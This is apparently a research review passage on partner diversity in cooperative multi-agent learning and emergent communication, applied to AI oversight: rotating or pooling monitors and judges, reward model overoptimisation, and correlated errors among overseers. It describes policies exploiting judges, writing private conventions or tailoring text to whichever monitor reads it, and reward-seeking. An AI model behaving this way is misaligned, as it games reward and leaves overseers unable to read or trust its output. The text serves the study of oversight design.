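All these methods finish the population before the agent starts to learn, so they cannot respond to what the agent finds difficult. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, alternate between training the agent and generating a new partner aimed at its current weaknesses. They measure a weakness by cooperative regret:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi_\phi,\pi_k)=J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k),\pi_k)-J(\pi_\phi,\pi_k)$$

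$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_k)$, the best response to partner $k$, is the policy that scores highest with that partner. Regret is high when the partner could do well with another policy but does not yet do well with this agent.

Maximising regret alone can produce useless partners. In one of the paper's examples, the partner chooses X or Y and the agent chooses A or B. If the partner chooses X, the team scores 5 whatever the agent does. If it chooses Y, the team scores 1 with A and 0 with B. An agent that always chooses B has a regret of 0 with X and 1 with Y, so maximising regret produces a partner that always chooses Y, and no agent can score more than 1 with that partner. The researchers therefore also reward the partner, with weight $\lambda$, for the score it can achieve with an agent that plays the best response to it. The partner's total reward is then $5\lambda$ for X and $1+\lambda$ for Y,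 so it chooses X once $\lambda$ exceeds a quarter.

A partner may still do well with its ideal teammate but be impossible for anyone else to work with. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook that shuts down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its ideal teammate keeps its distance, so a test that begins at the start of the game doesn't reveal the problem. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from situations that the agent gets into. In a small test game with a move that ends play and loses points, partners trained on regret from the start alone were almost certain to make that move in over a third of situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never made it.

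The agent practises with every partner generated so far, so that it does not forget the earlier ones. The researchers choose each partner equally often rather than favouring the hardest, because some may follow conventions that cannot be reconciled, and focusing on those would waste the agent's training. This is a reason to be cautious about Villin and colleagues' worst-case mix.

For each task, the researchers tested the agents with 9 to 13 partners that they had not trained with. Some of these came from self-play, some from a method that seeks partners needing different responses, and some from hand-written rules. Each cell below gives the average score, then the score with the worst partner as a percentage of the best known score with that partner:

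| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food collected) | 89.5 / 79% | 85.8 / 78% | 77.9 / 62% |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 175.1 / 34% | 145.2 / 27% | 129.0 / 25% |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 / 56% | 168.3 / 37% | 181.6 / 40% |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 83.2 / 39% | 71.7 / 24% | 72.1 / 30% |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 115.5 / 42% | 111.6 / 28% | 78.3 / 22% |
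| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 107.0 / 47% | 103.5 / 42% | 83.1 / 37% |

ROTATE beat all six rival methods on five of the six tasks, by both measures. On the sixth, Asymmetric Advantages, a method that simply trains partners to keep the agent's score low did better, scoring 258.6. Each cook in that task can make soup alone, so an agent that expects no help does well with anyone. Even ROTATE's agents lost more than half of the possible score with their worst partner in four of the five kitchens.

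The researchers also tested the agents with partners trained to imitate recorded human players, though no people took part in this test. ROTATE's agents scored between 61% and 87% of what the imitators score with copies of themselves. CoMeDi's agents did slightly better in two of the five kitchens but scored only 43% in another.

A developer could use the same idea of regret to choose overseers. If a monitor reads other models' reasoning well but not the policy's, the policy could probably write more clearly for it. Low scores from a monitor that understands no model's reasoning don't point to anything the policy could improve.

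### Partners described in words

In *PopGen*, a language model writes many more descriptions of partners' playing styles than the designer needs, selects the best, and turns each of those into a short program that plays the game. A model that can interpret images watches the program play and judges whether it follows its description, and another model suggests corrections. The finished programs matched their descriptions in about two thirds of games.

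The researchers trained agents with populations of four such partners and tested them with 16 scripted partners, four in each game, which they had designed without using language models. These are the average scores:

| Game | PopGen | Self-play runs | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.70 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| Foraging | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
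| Hunting | 1.59 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Overcooked | 120.9 | 63.4 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 86.3 |

PopGen's agents had the highest average score with 14 of the 16 partners. The two exceptions were Overcooked partners that only plated and served. PopGen's agents scored 53 with each, while CoMeDi's scored 141 and 112. In the landmark game and Overcooked, however, scores varied so much between runs that PopGen's lead over CoMeDi is uncertain.

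### A comparison with equal training budgets

*JaxAHT* (2026) compares these methods under more equal conditions. For most methods and tasks, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings. They chose the best combination using a separate set of partners, then gave methods of the same type equal amounts of training. The five tasks were two versions of foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi.

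No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi did best overall, and each led on at least one. The comparison's corresponding author is also ROTATE's first author, so it is not independent, but its results are less favourable to ROTATE than those in the original ROTATE paper. The comparison did not include PopGen, which appeared a month later.

Fictitious co-play did much better in *JaxAHT*'s tests than in PopGen's. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less strictly for computation. In PopGen's Overcooked tests, fictitious co-play also had poor partners to train with, because the self-play agents had barely learned to serve soup. This simple method may therefore be better than its critics' results imply, if the training runs are long enough.

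Agents trained with a varied population of partners sometimes scored higher with a given partner than agents trained with that partner alone. *JaxAHT* attributes this to skills that transfer from easier partners to harder ones. If the same happens with overseers, training a model with more of them would not necessarily make it less clear to any one of them.

### Recognising the partner

An agent can score highly with many partners without behaving in a way that everyone understands. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, and each partner always pulls its own favourite among the nine better levers. An agent can guess in the first round, see which lever its partner pulls and then copy it. It averages about 0.91 per round with every such partner, including those it has never met. The agent has learned to identify and follow each partner's convention, but it has not found a lever that strangers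 would choose.

The agents in these experiments do something similar. Wang and colleagues give their agent a record of the game so far, which it needs to tell different types of partner apart. PopGen's Overcooked agent changed roles to suit its partner. With a partner that loaded the pot but never served, it added 0.2 onions to the pot and served 8.1 soups per game on average. With a partner that served but never loaded, it added 5.2 onions and served none. It may not have identified its partner, since it could tell what to do from whether the pot was full.

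*JaxAHT* also tested agents with an extra component for inferring what kind of partner they have. The more elaborate version helped considerably in Overcooked, where partners take different roles, but it made little difference in foraging and hurt performance in the small version of Hanabi. Even without the component, ordinary agents with a memory can learn to infer their partner's type when a task requires it.

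Some researchers train agents directly to recognise their partners. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) treats each partner's behaviour as a separate task. Its agent uses the record of recent games with its current partner to predict the best response to that partner, without changing its weights. People who played with the agent preferred it as a collaborator. This flexibility is useful in a teammate, but a model that writes differently for each overseer may be hard for anyone else to read.

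Sriraman and colleagues use languages as an example of conventions. An agent that has practised with English and French speakers can do well with all of them by answering each in their own language. Its average score would be excellent, but someone who knows only English could not read half of its transcripts. Sriraman and colleagues also train agents to probe what a partner can do, then steer it towards the best convention it knows. Such probing would be concerning in a model under oversight.

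To write differently for each overseer, a model needs some clue about who will read its text. In a game, it can get clues from its partner's actions as they play, but an overseer that reads only finished text gives it none before it has written the text. The prompt may still reveal the reader, or the developer may always use one monitor for code and another for mathematics, in which case the model only needs to recognise the task. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models changed their behaviour according to what they believed about the grader, which suggests that capable models can use such information.

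### One text for several overseers

Developers can prevent this switching by giving the same output to every overseer and rewarding the model for the combined score. The model then has to commit to one text before any of them reads it. Let $r_j(x,y)$ be overseer $j$'s score for text $y$ in answer to problem $x$. With $n$ overseers,

$$\max_{y}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j(x,y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{y}\,r_j(x,y)$$

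The left side is the most a model can earn with one text for everyone. The right side is what it can earn if it knows its reader and writes a separate text for each. The difference is the extra reward available for recognising the overseer, and scoring the same text with all of them removes it. In this invented example, two monitors score three ways of writing the same reasoning:

| Way of writing | Monitor A | Monitor B | Average |
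|---|---|---|---|
| A's private convention | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B's private convention | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plain language | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A model that knows which monitor will read its text scores 1.0 every time by switching between their conventions. If both monitors read the same text, the model scores highest, at 0.8, by using plain language. Plain language also helps a third reader who knows neither convention.

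Drawing one overseer at random for each text gives the same reward on average as using the mean score of all the overseers, as long as the model has no information about which one was drawn. But the reward is noisier, because a text may get a lenient or a strict overseer. The difference can matter in practice. Sivakumaran and colleagues lost most of their method's benefit on two tests when they replaced three listeners with one drawn at random.

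The method works only if some way of writing suits all the overseers. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which two agents must pick up different objects at the same time. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no single choice works with both. Monitors that read ordinary language should usually have more in common than these partners do, but a very weak monitor might need every step spelled out while another gives long texts lower scores.

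A model can also combine several tricks in one text, which it can't do in a single move in a game. If one monitor gives higher scores to texts with quotations and another to texts with a calm closing paragraph, the model can include both. Scoring each text with both monitors doesn't prevent this, though it does stop the model from switching tricks to suit each monitor.

### What varied training may favour

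Varied training may also encourage models to seek reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. If the designers had moved the coin around, only looking for it would have reliably earned reward. Similarly, when graders vary, a model earns less reward from habits that suit one particular grader, but it can still earn reward by working out what the current grader rewards.

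The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Its premise is that reasoning patterns that correlate with high reward become more common during training. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training updates. If they all go to one task, every update can reinforce a habit that works only on that task. If they are split evenly across 20 tasks, only 50 can reinforce that habit, while all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works on every task.

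In the post's toy model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even when such reasoning is very rare at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each time its starting probability falls by a given factor, the variety needed rises by a roughly constant factor.

The hypothesis concerns varied training in general, including the special case where all the overseers read the same text. In that case, the model gains nothing by identifying an individual reader, but it can still gain by learning what overseers in general reward. Clear and honest reasoning also works across overseers, so variety should favour it over private conventions. Which of these two strategies the model learns faster probably depends on how often the overseers reward text that is pleasing but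 false.

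## Changing the partner or overseer during training

A developer with several overseers can use them all at once or one after another. If the same overseers stay throughout training and learn alongside the model, they and the model have time to develop a private code. A replacement overseer doesn't know the code, so the model loses reward until the replacement can follow its text. Writing habits that new overseers learn quickly lose the model the least reward at each change, so those habits should be the ones that last.

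### A listener that keeps starting over

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this idea with small networks that began with no language. A speaker sees one of 32 objects, which combine eight colours with four shapes, and sends two symbols from an alphabet of eight to a listener. The listener sees the same object among four others and picks one. Both score 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise.

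The researchers trained some speakers with one listener for 300,000 steps. For others, they replaced the listener with an untrained network every 6,000 steps, so each speaker taught 50 listeners in turn. They ran each version 1,000 times. Speakers in both versions ended with a success rate of about 97%, so the success rate alone did not show any difference between their languages.

To measure how teachable a language was, Li and Bowling froze the speaker and trained 30 new listeners with it for 1,000 steps each. As training went on, languages became easier to teach if the listener kept changing and harder if it stayed the same.

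The researchers also measured structure, using what linguists call topographic similarity:

$$T=-\rho\,(s_{ij},\,d_{ij})$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is how alike objects $i$ and $j$ are, $d_{ij}$ is how many symbols their messages differ by, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of objects. A language that always uses one symbol for colour and the other for shape scores 1. When the researchers shuffled the messages of such a language among the objects, the score fell to 0.13 on average, and new listeners learned the shuffled version much more slowly. In the main experiment, the score rose to 0.59 with changing listeners and fell to 0.51 with a permanent listener.

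One of the best languages from the changing-listener version shows why structure helps a newcomer. In it, "bg" means a black square, "hg" a blue square and "bd" a black star. A listener that has learned these three messages can work out that "hd" means a blue star.

The difference between 0.59 and 0.51 is modest, and the measure can miss structure when a language has several forms for one meaning, as later work cited in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) shows. The teaching test, which does not depend on that measure, also favoured changing listeners. But even if the code is easy to learn, a person would still have to learn what "b" and "g" stand for.

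### Why ten listeners did worse than one

Li and Bowling expected a larger group of listeners to strengthen the effect. They gave the speaker 2 or 10 listeners at once, sent every message to all of them and rewarded the speaker with their average score. Each listener still lasted 6,000 steps, but the replacements were staggered. The table runs from the most teachable language to the least:

| Listeners | Replacement | Final structure | Success just after a replacement |
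|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 6,000 steps | 0.59 | 20% |
| 2 | One every 3,000 steps | 0.57 | about 55% |
| 10 | One every 600 steps | about 0.56 | about 82% |
| 1 | Never | 0.51 | – |

The last column suggests an explanation. A new listener guesses at random and is right one time in five, so a speaker with no other listener loses most of its reward at once. A speaker with nine other listeners that still understand the old language loses little and has almost no reason to change.

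The speaker's training objective also includes a bonus for randomness:

$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda\times\text{entropy of the speaker's messages}$$

When the reward collapses, the entropy bonus counts for more, so the speaker's messages become more varied. The speaker unlearns part of its old convention and tries alternatives, and the ones the new listener learns fastest earn reward first. The speaker's entropy did jump at each replacement when there were one or two listeners, but not when there were ten, replaced at staggered times. When the researchers halved the bonus's weight, $\lambda$, the speaker explored too little for new listeners to make a visible difference.

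The next experiment replaced all the listeners in a group at once. Structure rose to 0.59 with both 2 and 10 listeners, so gradual turnover had been the problem, not group size. Without any replacement, larger groups did slightly better than a single listener. A developer who swaps one monitor in a panel of ten may therefore put very little pressure on the model to change its old habits, because the other nine still reward them.

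### Larger communities of people and networks

In an experiment by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), however, 150 people in groups of different sizes invented languages in a similar game, and the larger groups produced simpler and more consistent ones. Galke and Raviv attribute findings like this to limited memory. People in a large group struggle to remember a separate usage for each partner, so they prefer forms that are easy to learn and extend. This explanation may not apply to neural networks, which have far more capacity than these games require and can memorise many separate usages.

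However, the human experiments do not separate group size from partner replacement. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* (Fay and Ellison, 2013) describes a drawing game in which members of eight-person groups played six games with each of the other seven members in turn. Members of two-person groups played all 42 games with the same partner. People in the larger groups therefore changed partners every six games, much like Li and Bowling's speaker.

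*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews what happens when a speaker changes partners. A speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shorten it to "martini" within a few rounds with the same partner. Someone who missed those rounds often can't understand the short form. In one classic experiment, speakers who got a new partner went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. In a drawing game where people changed partners within groups of eight, they started over with their first few partners, but their first drawings for later partners looked more and more like the ones they had already settled on. That study had only four groups.

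These speakers knew that their partner had changed. Li and Bowling's speaker received no signal of the change except a drop in its reward, and it changed its language by trial and error.

In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested how group size affects the languages that networks develop, without replacing any agents. They paired speakers and listeners at random from groups of increasing size. When all the agents learned in the same way, larger groups did not develop better languages, and by some measures they did worse.

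The researchers then made some agents learn more slowly by updating them less often. With two speakers and two listeners, the languages were most structured when the speakers learned much faster than the listeners. Rita and colleagues suggest that a slow listener barely changes, so a fast speaker has to find the few messages that the listener already handles well. When learning speeds varied at random across the group, increasing the number of speakers from 2 to 20 raised structure by 22% on average and made the results more consistent between runs. The large mixed groups came close to the best result from the smallest groups but remained below it.

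Galke and Raviv describe another way to recover the size effect. Michel and colleagues (2023) combined each speaker with a listener to form a single agent that, like a person, both speaks and understands. Larger groups of these agents developed more structured languages. But Galke and Raviv call periodic resets the most reliable method. They suggest that agents keep whatever worked first if they don't have to teach a language again.

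Researchers can also add a new agent after training as a test. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes groups of three agents that came to read each other's signals as intended 98% of the time. When a new agent joined, the groups returned to near-perfect communication.

### Newcomers that already know the language

Monitors that are language models have already learned a human language. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this with small networks, a colour-naming game, in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*. They first trained a speaker and its listeners separately on colour names that people had used, so every new listener had already learned ordinary colour words. The speaker then learned from reward in a game where it named one of three colours and the listener had to pick it out. It trained for 30 rounds, either with one listener throughout,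 with five listeners for six rounds each, or with 30 listeners for one round each.

The researchers measured how regular the resulting colour categories were. In a regular category, any shade between two greens is also called green, and human categories tend to have this property. They also measured drift, the distance between the speaker's typical shade for each word and the human one:

| Speaker | Regularity | Drift from human usage | Words in use |
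|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 0.60 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| After 1 listener | 0.24 | 39.7 | 31.8 |
| After 5 listeners | 0.28 | 42.0 | 23.6 |
| After 30 listeners | 0.31 | 49.2 | 21.7 |

More listeners made the categories more regular, bringing them close to the human figure of 0.32, but also moved the meanings of words further from human usage. A language can become more systematic, and so easier for the next listener, without becoming more like human language.

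In this experiment, better grounding in human language protected the meanings of words, but rotation did not. When the researchers repeated rare colour words in the practice before the game until each appeared at least 200 times, drift fell to between 27 and 29 with any number of listeners.

The new listeners kept learning during the game, which may be why they did not get the speaker to return to ordinary usage. A listener that knows the human meaning of "green" can still adjust to a speaker that uses the word oddly. If the listener were frozen, the speaker would have to adjust instead, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

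### A rotation that made little difference

Rotating partners can also fail to help because the agents have no private convention to remove. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained teams of two observers and two drones to find and chase moving targets. In ordinary training, each agent learned alongside the same three teammates. In the rotating version, the researchers kept three policies for each position, each trained by a different learning algorithm, and drew one at random for every practice episode.

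They then replaced one agent with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm. Agents trained with rotation averaged 174.5 points and agents trained the ordinary way averaged 129.4, but scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 180 and 154. LeRoy and Kolb conclude from the overlap in scores that the difference is not statistically significant. Rotation also took three times as many training steps in total, because three policies had to learn each role.

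The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard deviation measures how much single episodes vary, not how uncertain their average is. With about 110 independent episodes per method, a 45-point gap would be roughly twice its standard error. LeRoy and Kolb don't report the number of test episodes or a significance test, so the result neither establishes nor rules out a benefit.

The scores from ordinary training are more informative. Agents trained this way averaged 125 with their usual teammates and 129 with a stranger on the team, so they had apparently not formed a convention that excluded outsiders. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates already keep changing during ordinary training because they are still learning. The test was mild, though, since only one teammate was new.

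### Replacing a reward model

The nearest equivalent in work with language models is iterated training on human preferences. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced the reward model in each of four rounds. A model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of people, chose between pairs of the policy's latest answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on those choices, always starting from the same checkpoint, and then used it to train the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

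In the first round, long training pushed the larger model's score for the policy below zero. In later rounds the score stayed positive, and the gap between the two models' scores narrowed. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, but the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent after four.

New reward models did best when trained on all the preferences collected so far, rather than only the latest ones. A policy trained against the newest reward model did about as well as one trained against the average of all the reward models, though averaging helped more with larger reward models of 160 million parameters.

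The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from its original weights in each round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had severely exploited the reward model, and its average score from the larger model did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of randomness, which left the policy with few alternatives to try.

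This agrees with Li and Bowling's account. Their speaker kept its weights and still improved, but it had a bonus that kept its choices varied. A new overseer can stop rewarding an old habit, but it can reward a different behavior only if the model produces one. Kirchner and colleagues avoided the problem in their prover-verifier game by restarting both models every round.

Each replacement in Wolf and colleagues' experiment also brought new information about the policy's latest mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what changing the overseer alone would do. It measured preference scores and did not test whether anyone could follow the text more easily.

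### What a developer could change

A frozen monitor can't learn the policy's code, so switching to a new one should favour ordinary language more strongly than Li and Bowling's untrained listeners did. But the switch also favours language that fits the new monitor's own mistakes. Which habits stop being rewarded depends on how the new overseer differs from the old one.

The smallest change is to give the same judge a new prompt. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that can pick the judge's prompt at random for each call to keep a policy from fitting itself to one wording. The paper reports no test of whether this works. Random prompts could remove the policy's habits that depend on a prompt's wording, but the judge's weights, and any weaknesses in them, stay the same.

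Replacing the overseer with one newly trained from the same starting model adds a little more variation. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were related in this way. In Hanabi, agents that differed only in their random seed shared habits that people did not understand, and successive versions of one monitor could also share such habits.

A judge from another model family is likely to differ more, which creates a practical problem with the scores. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models judge one another's answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For answers by a small Qwen model, Llama gave an average of 8.39 and Claude 5.99. Suppose a judge's score is the answer's quality $q_i$ plus the judge's usual leniency $\gamma$. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem by subtracting their average score. If one judge scores all the attempts, its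 leniency cancels:

$$(q_i+\gamma)-(\bar q+\gamma)=q_i-\bar q$$

If Llama scored one attempt at a problem and Claude scored another, the policy would learn from the difference in leniency as if it were a difference in quality. A developer who rotates judges should therefore use the same judge for every attempt at a problem and switch only between problems. This does not completely remove the effect of leniency, because a judge's leniency also depends on the answer. Llama's and Claude's scores were only 0.3 points apart for answers by Gemini.

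New people are the most expensive replacement and the only one that directly tests whether people can follow the text. They also need replacing eventually because, like the partner who understands "martini", a reviewer who has read one model's reasoning for months may no longer notice what a newcomer wouldn't understand.

### How long each overseer should stay

If overseers change after every small training step, the policy hardly moves between one and the next. With a step size of $\eta$ and $K$ overseers whose scores are $J_1$ to $J_K$, the total change to the policy's weights over one full cycle is approximately

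$$\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla J_k=\eta K\,\nabla\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k\Big)$$

$K$ steps on the average score would produce the same change. Very fast rotation is therefore much like a standing panel, and it lacks the abrupt fall in reward that drove Li and Bowling's result.

Keeping each judge for a long time has the opposite risk. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, some policies got halfway to fooling their judge completely in fewer than 100 training steps. If each judge stayed much longer than that, the policy would have time to adapt to each one in turn, and it would probably end up suiting the last one best.

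Nobody seems to have measured the best interval between changes of partner or overseer for language models. Li and Bowling chose 6,000 steps because speakers and listeners could reach a high success rate in that time. When they repeated the experiment with 512 objects, they allowed 15,000 steps and saw the same trends. Zhang and colleagues shortened the time with each listener as they added listeners, so their results do not separate the effect of shorter intervals from the effect of more listeners.

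After a change of overseer, a policy soon drops a habit that the new overseer penalizes, but it may keep one that the new overseer ignores. If monitor A rewards long quotations and monitor B doesn't score them, the policy may still use them when A returns. Good habits that A checked for can also fade if B doesn't check for them. Wolf and colleagues' best reward models kept learning from all the earlier preferences, which suggests that each new overseer should keep the corrections from earlier overseers. A developer can also periodically rescore the policy with the old overseers to see whether its scores have fallen.

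### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared language models trained with one judge, several judges and rotating judges under otherwise equal conditions. The closest results each cover part of the question.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared training with one judge to training with two. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to answer medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a public medical benchmark. The model scored 0.296 with Gemini as the training judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek and 0.307 with the average of both, so averaging did worse than using DeepSeek alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the answers on which the two judges disagreed most. They did not try alternating between the judges.

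Zhu and colleagues did compare all these arrangements, but only for ranking finished models. With the same number of judge calls, they had one judge score everything, drew a judge at random for each answer, had all five judges score fewer answers, or gave each answer to the next judge in a fixed cycle. Apart from differences between questions, the variance of a model's average score in the last three cases is

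$$V_{\text{random}}=\frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB},\qquad V_{\text{all}}=\frac{K\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB},\qquad V_{\text{cycle}}=\frac{\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

for $n$ questions, $B$ judge calls per question and $K$ judges. Here $\sigma_\beta^2$ is the variation between a model's answers to one question, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ the variation in the judges' leniency and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ everything else. The cycle has the lowest variance because each judge appears equally often, so their differences in leniency cancel, and no call goes on scoring the same answer twice. On one benchmark, a single judge put a different model first from the full panel in 51% of trials. The figure was 33% with random judges, 27% with all five and 20% with the cycle.

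These models were not learning from the scores. A policy in training changes between one judge's turn and the next, and may learn to exploit whichever judge is scoring it. Rotating the judges also does not remove biases that all five share.

Liu and colleagues trained policies that learned to exploit small judges, which had themselves been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Among the remedies they name for future work are updated prompts and groups of judges. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same number of judge calls. One copy would have a single judge, another would have three judges score every text, and others would have the three judges take turns, switching either often or rarely. A policy that has stopped exploring may keep its old habits when the judge changes, so the copies with rotating judges should be trained both with and without a restart at each change.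 Judges from other model families and people new to the model's writing would then read the results.

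## Which errors a panel of overseers can correct

Averaging three judges' scores cuts the effect of a mistake that only one of them makes by two thirds, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a mistake that all three make. A panel therefore helps more when its members' mistakes overlap less.

### Shared and private errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for judges that give numerical scores. In a simple version of their model, overseer $j$ gives text $y$ the score

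$$r_j(y)=q(y)+c(y)+u_j(y)$$

where $q$ is the text's true quality, $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is that overseer's private error. If every overseer gives an extra point for a calm closing paragraph, the point belongs to $c$. If only one overseer favours long quotations, that belongs to its own $u_j$. The model assumes that developers have already corrected for general leniency, so that errors average zero, and that private errors are independent of each other and of the shared error.

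Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one overseer's total error and $\rho$ the correlation between two overseers' errors. The error in the average score of $J$ overseers combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If all the errors were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of overseers is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance as the real panel:

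$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

If the overseers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five overseers count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent overseers, and twenty count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6. A panel of any size would count as no more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the shared error has a variance of 0.6 and each private error has a variance of 0.4. Averaging five overseers cuts the private part to 0.08, and averaging twenty cuts it to 0.02. The shared part stays at 0.6, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.68 with five overseers and only to 0.62 with twenty.

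### Why stronger search magnifies the remaining error

Variance describes the error on a typical text, whereas training looks for texts with high scores, and some of those score highly because the panel overrates them. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple form of this search, in which a model writes $K$ texts and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. If the panel's errors follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, the expected amount by which it overrates the winner is at most

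$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

For the five overseers in the example, this limit is about 1.8 when they choose among 10 texts and 3.1 when they choose among 1,000. Expanding the panel to twenty lowers the limit for 1,000 texts only to 2.9. The limit returns to 3.1 if the model writes about 1,950 texts, so roughly doubling the number of texts cancels the improvement in the guarantee from adding fifteen overseers.

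The formula gives an upper limit on overrating, so the actual amount may be smaller. But reinforcement learning adapts to earlier scores, and may move the policy towards texts on which nobody has measured the overseers' errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to adaptive searches, provided the errors stay equally well behaved at every step, but they warn that this condition can fail during training.

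### What disagreement can reveal

A developer might treat disagreement among overseers as a warning sign. Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the overseers' scores and the panel's average. In the simple model, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error does not appear in $D$ because it moves every score and the average by the same amount. In the example with five overseers, doubling the variance of the shared error from 0.6 to 1.2 would raise the variance of the panel's error from 0.68 to 1.28 but leave $D$ at 0.32. Conversely, overseers with large but independent errors may disagree widely and still have an accurate average.

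Collecting more scores from the same panel does not correct an error that every overseer shares. If every overseer adds a point for a calm closing paragraph, their scores are the same as they would be if such a paragraph really made a text one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any part of a shared error can be counted as quality instead without changing any score. To tell error from quality, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a known answer, a repeatable test or the judgement of people who read the text differently.

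### Outside checks have errors too

Many studies measure a panel's errors against one stronger judge. When that judge is wrong, every overseer that was right appears to have made the same mistake, so noise in the judge's answers looks like an error the overseers share. If the judge's error has variance $\tau^2$, the panel's apparent error variance rises by $\tau^2$, while disagreement within the panel stays the same.

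Two outside checks can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The developer measures each overseer's errors against each check separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels noise that appears in only one set. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the resulting estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, however noisy the checks were.

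Finding two such checks is harder in practice. When the researchers compared two held-out judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a developer's estimate of the panel's errors would therefore depend heavily on which judge served as the check. Pairing an exact verifier with a judge is more credible, but it requires tasks with answers that a verifier can confirm.

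Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real reward models. Four of them, from three model families, counted as only about 1.5. In a more controlled test, they formed every possible panel from five reward models and had each panel choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The small model that wrote the answers was usually wrong, but at least one of its 32 answers was right for about 37% of the problems. When all five reward models chose by average score, they picked a right answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models managed on average. The full panel also overrated its choices less, but it still failed on most of the problems that had a right answer to choose.

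### How alike real overseers are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their mistakes. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies.

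A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging will mark that answer as right. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

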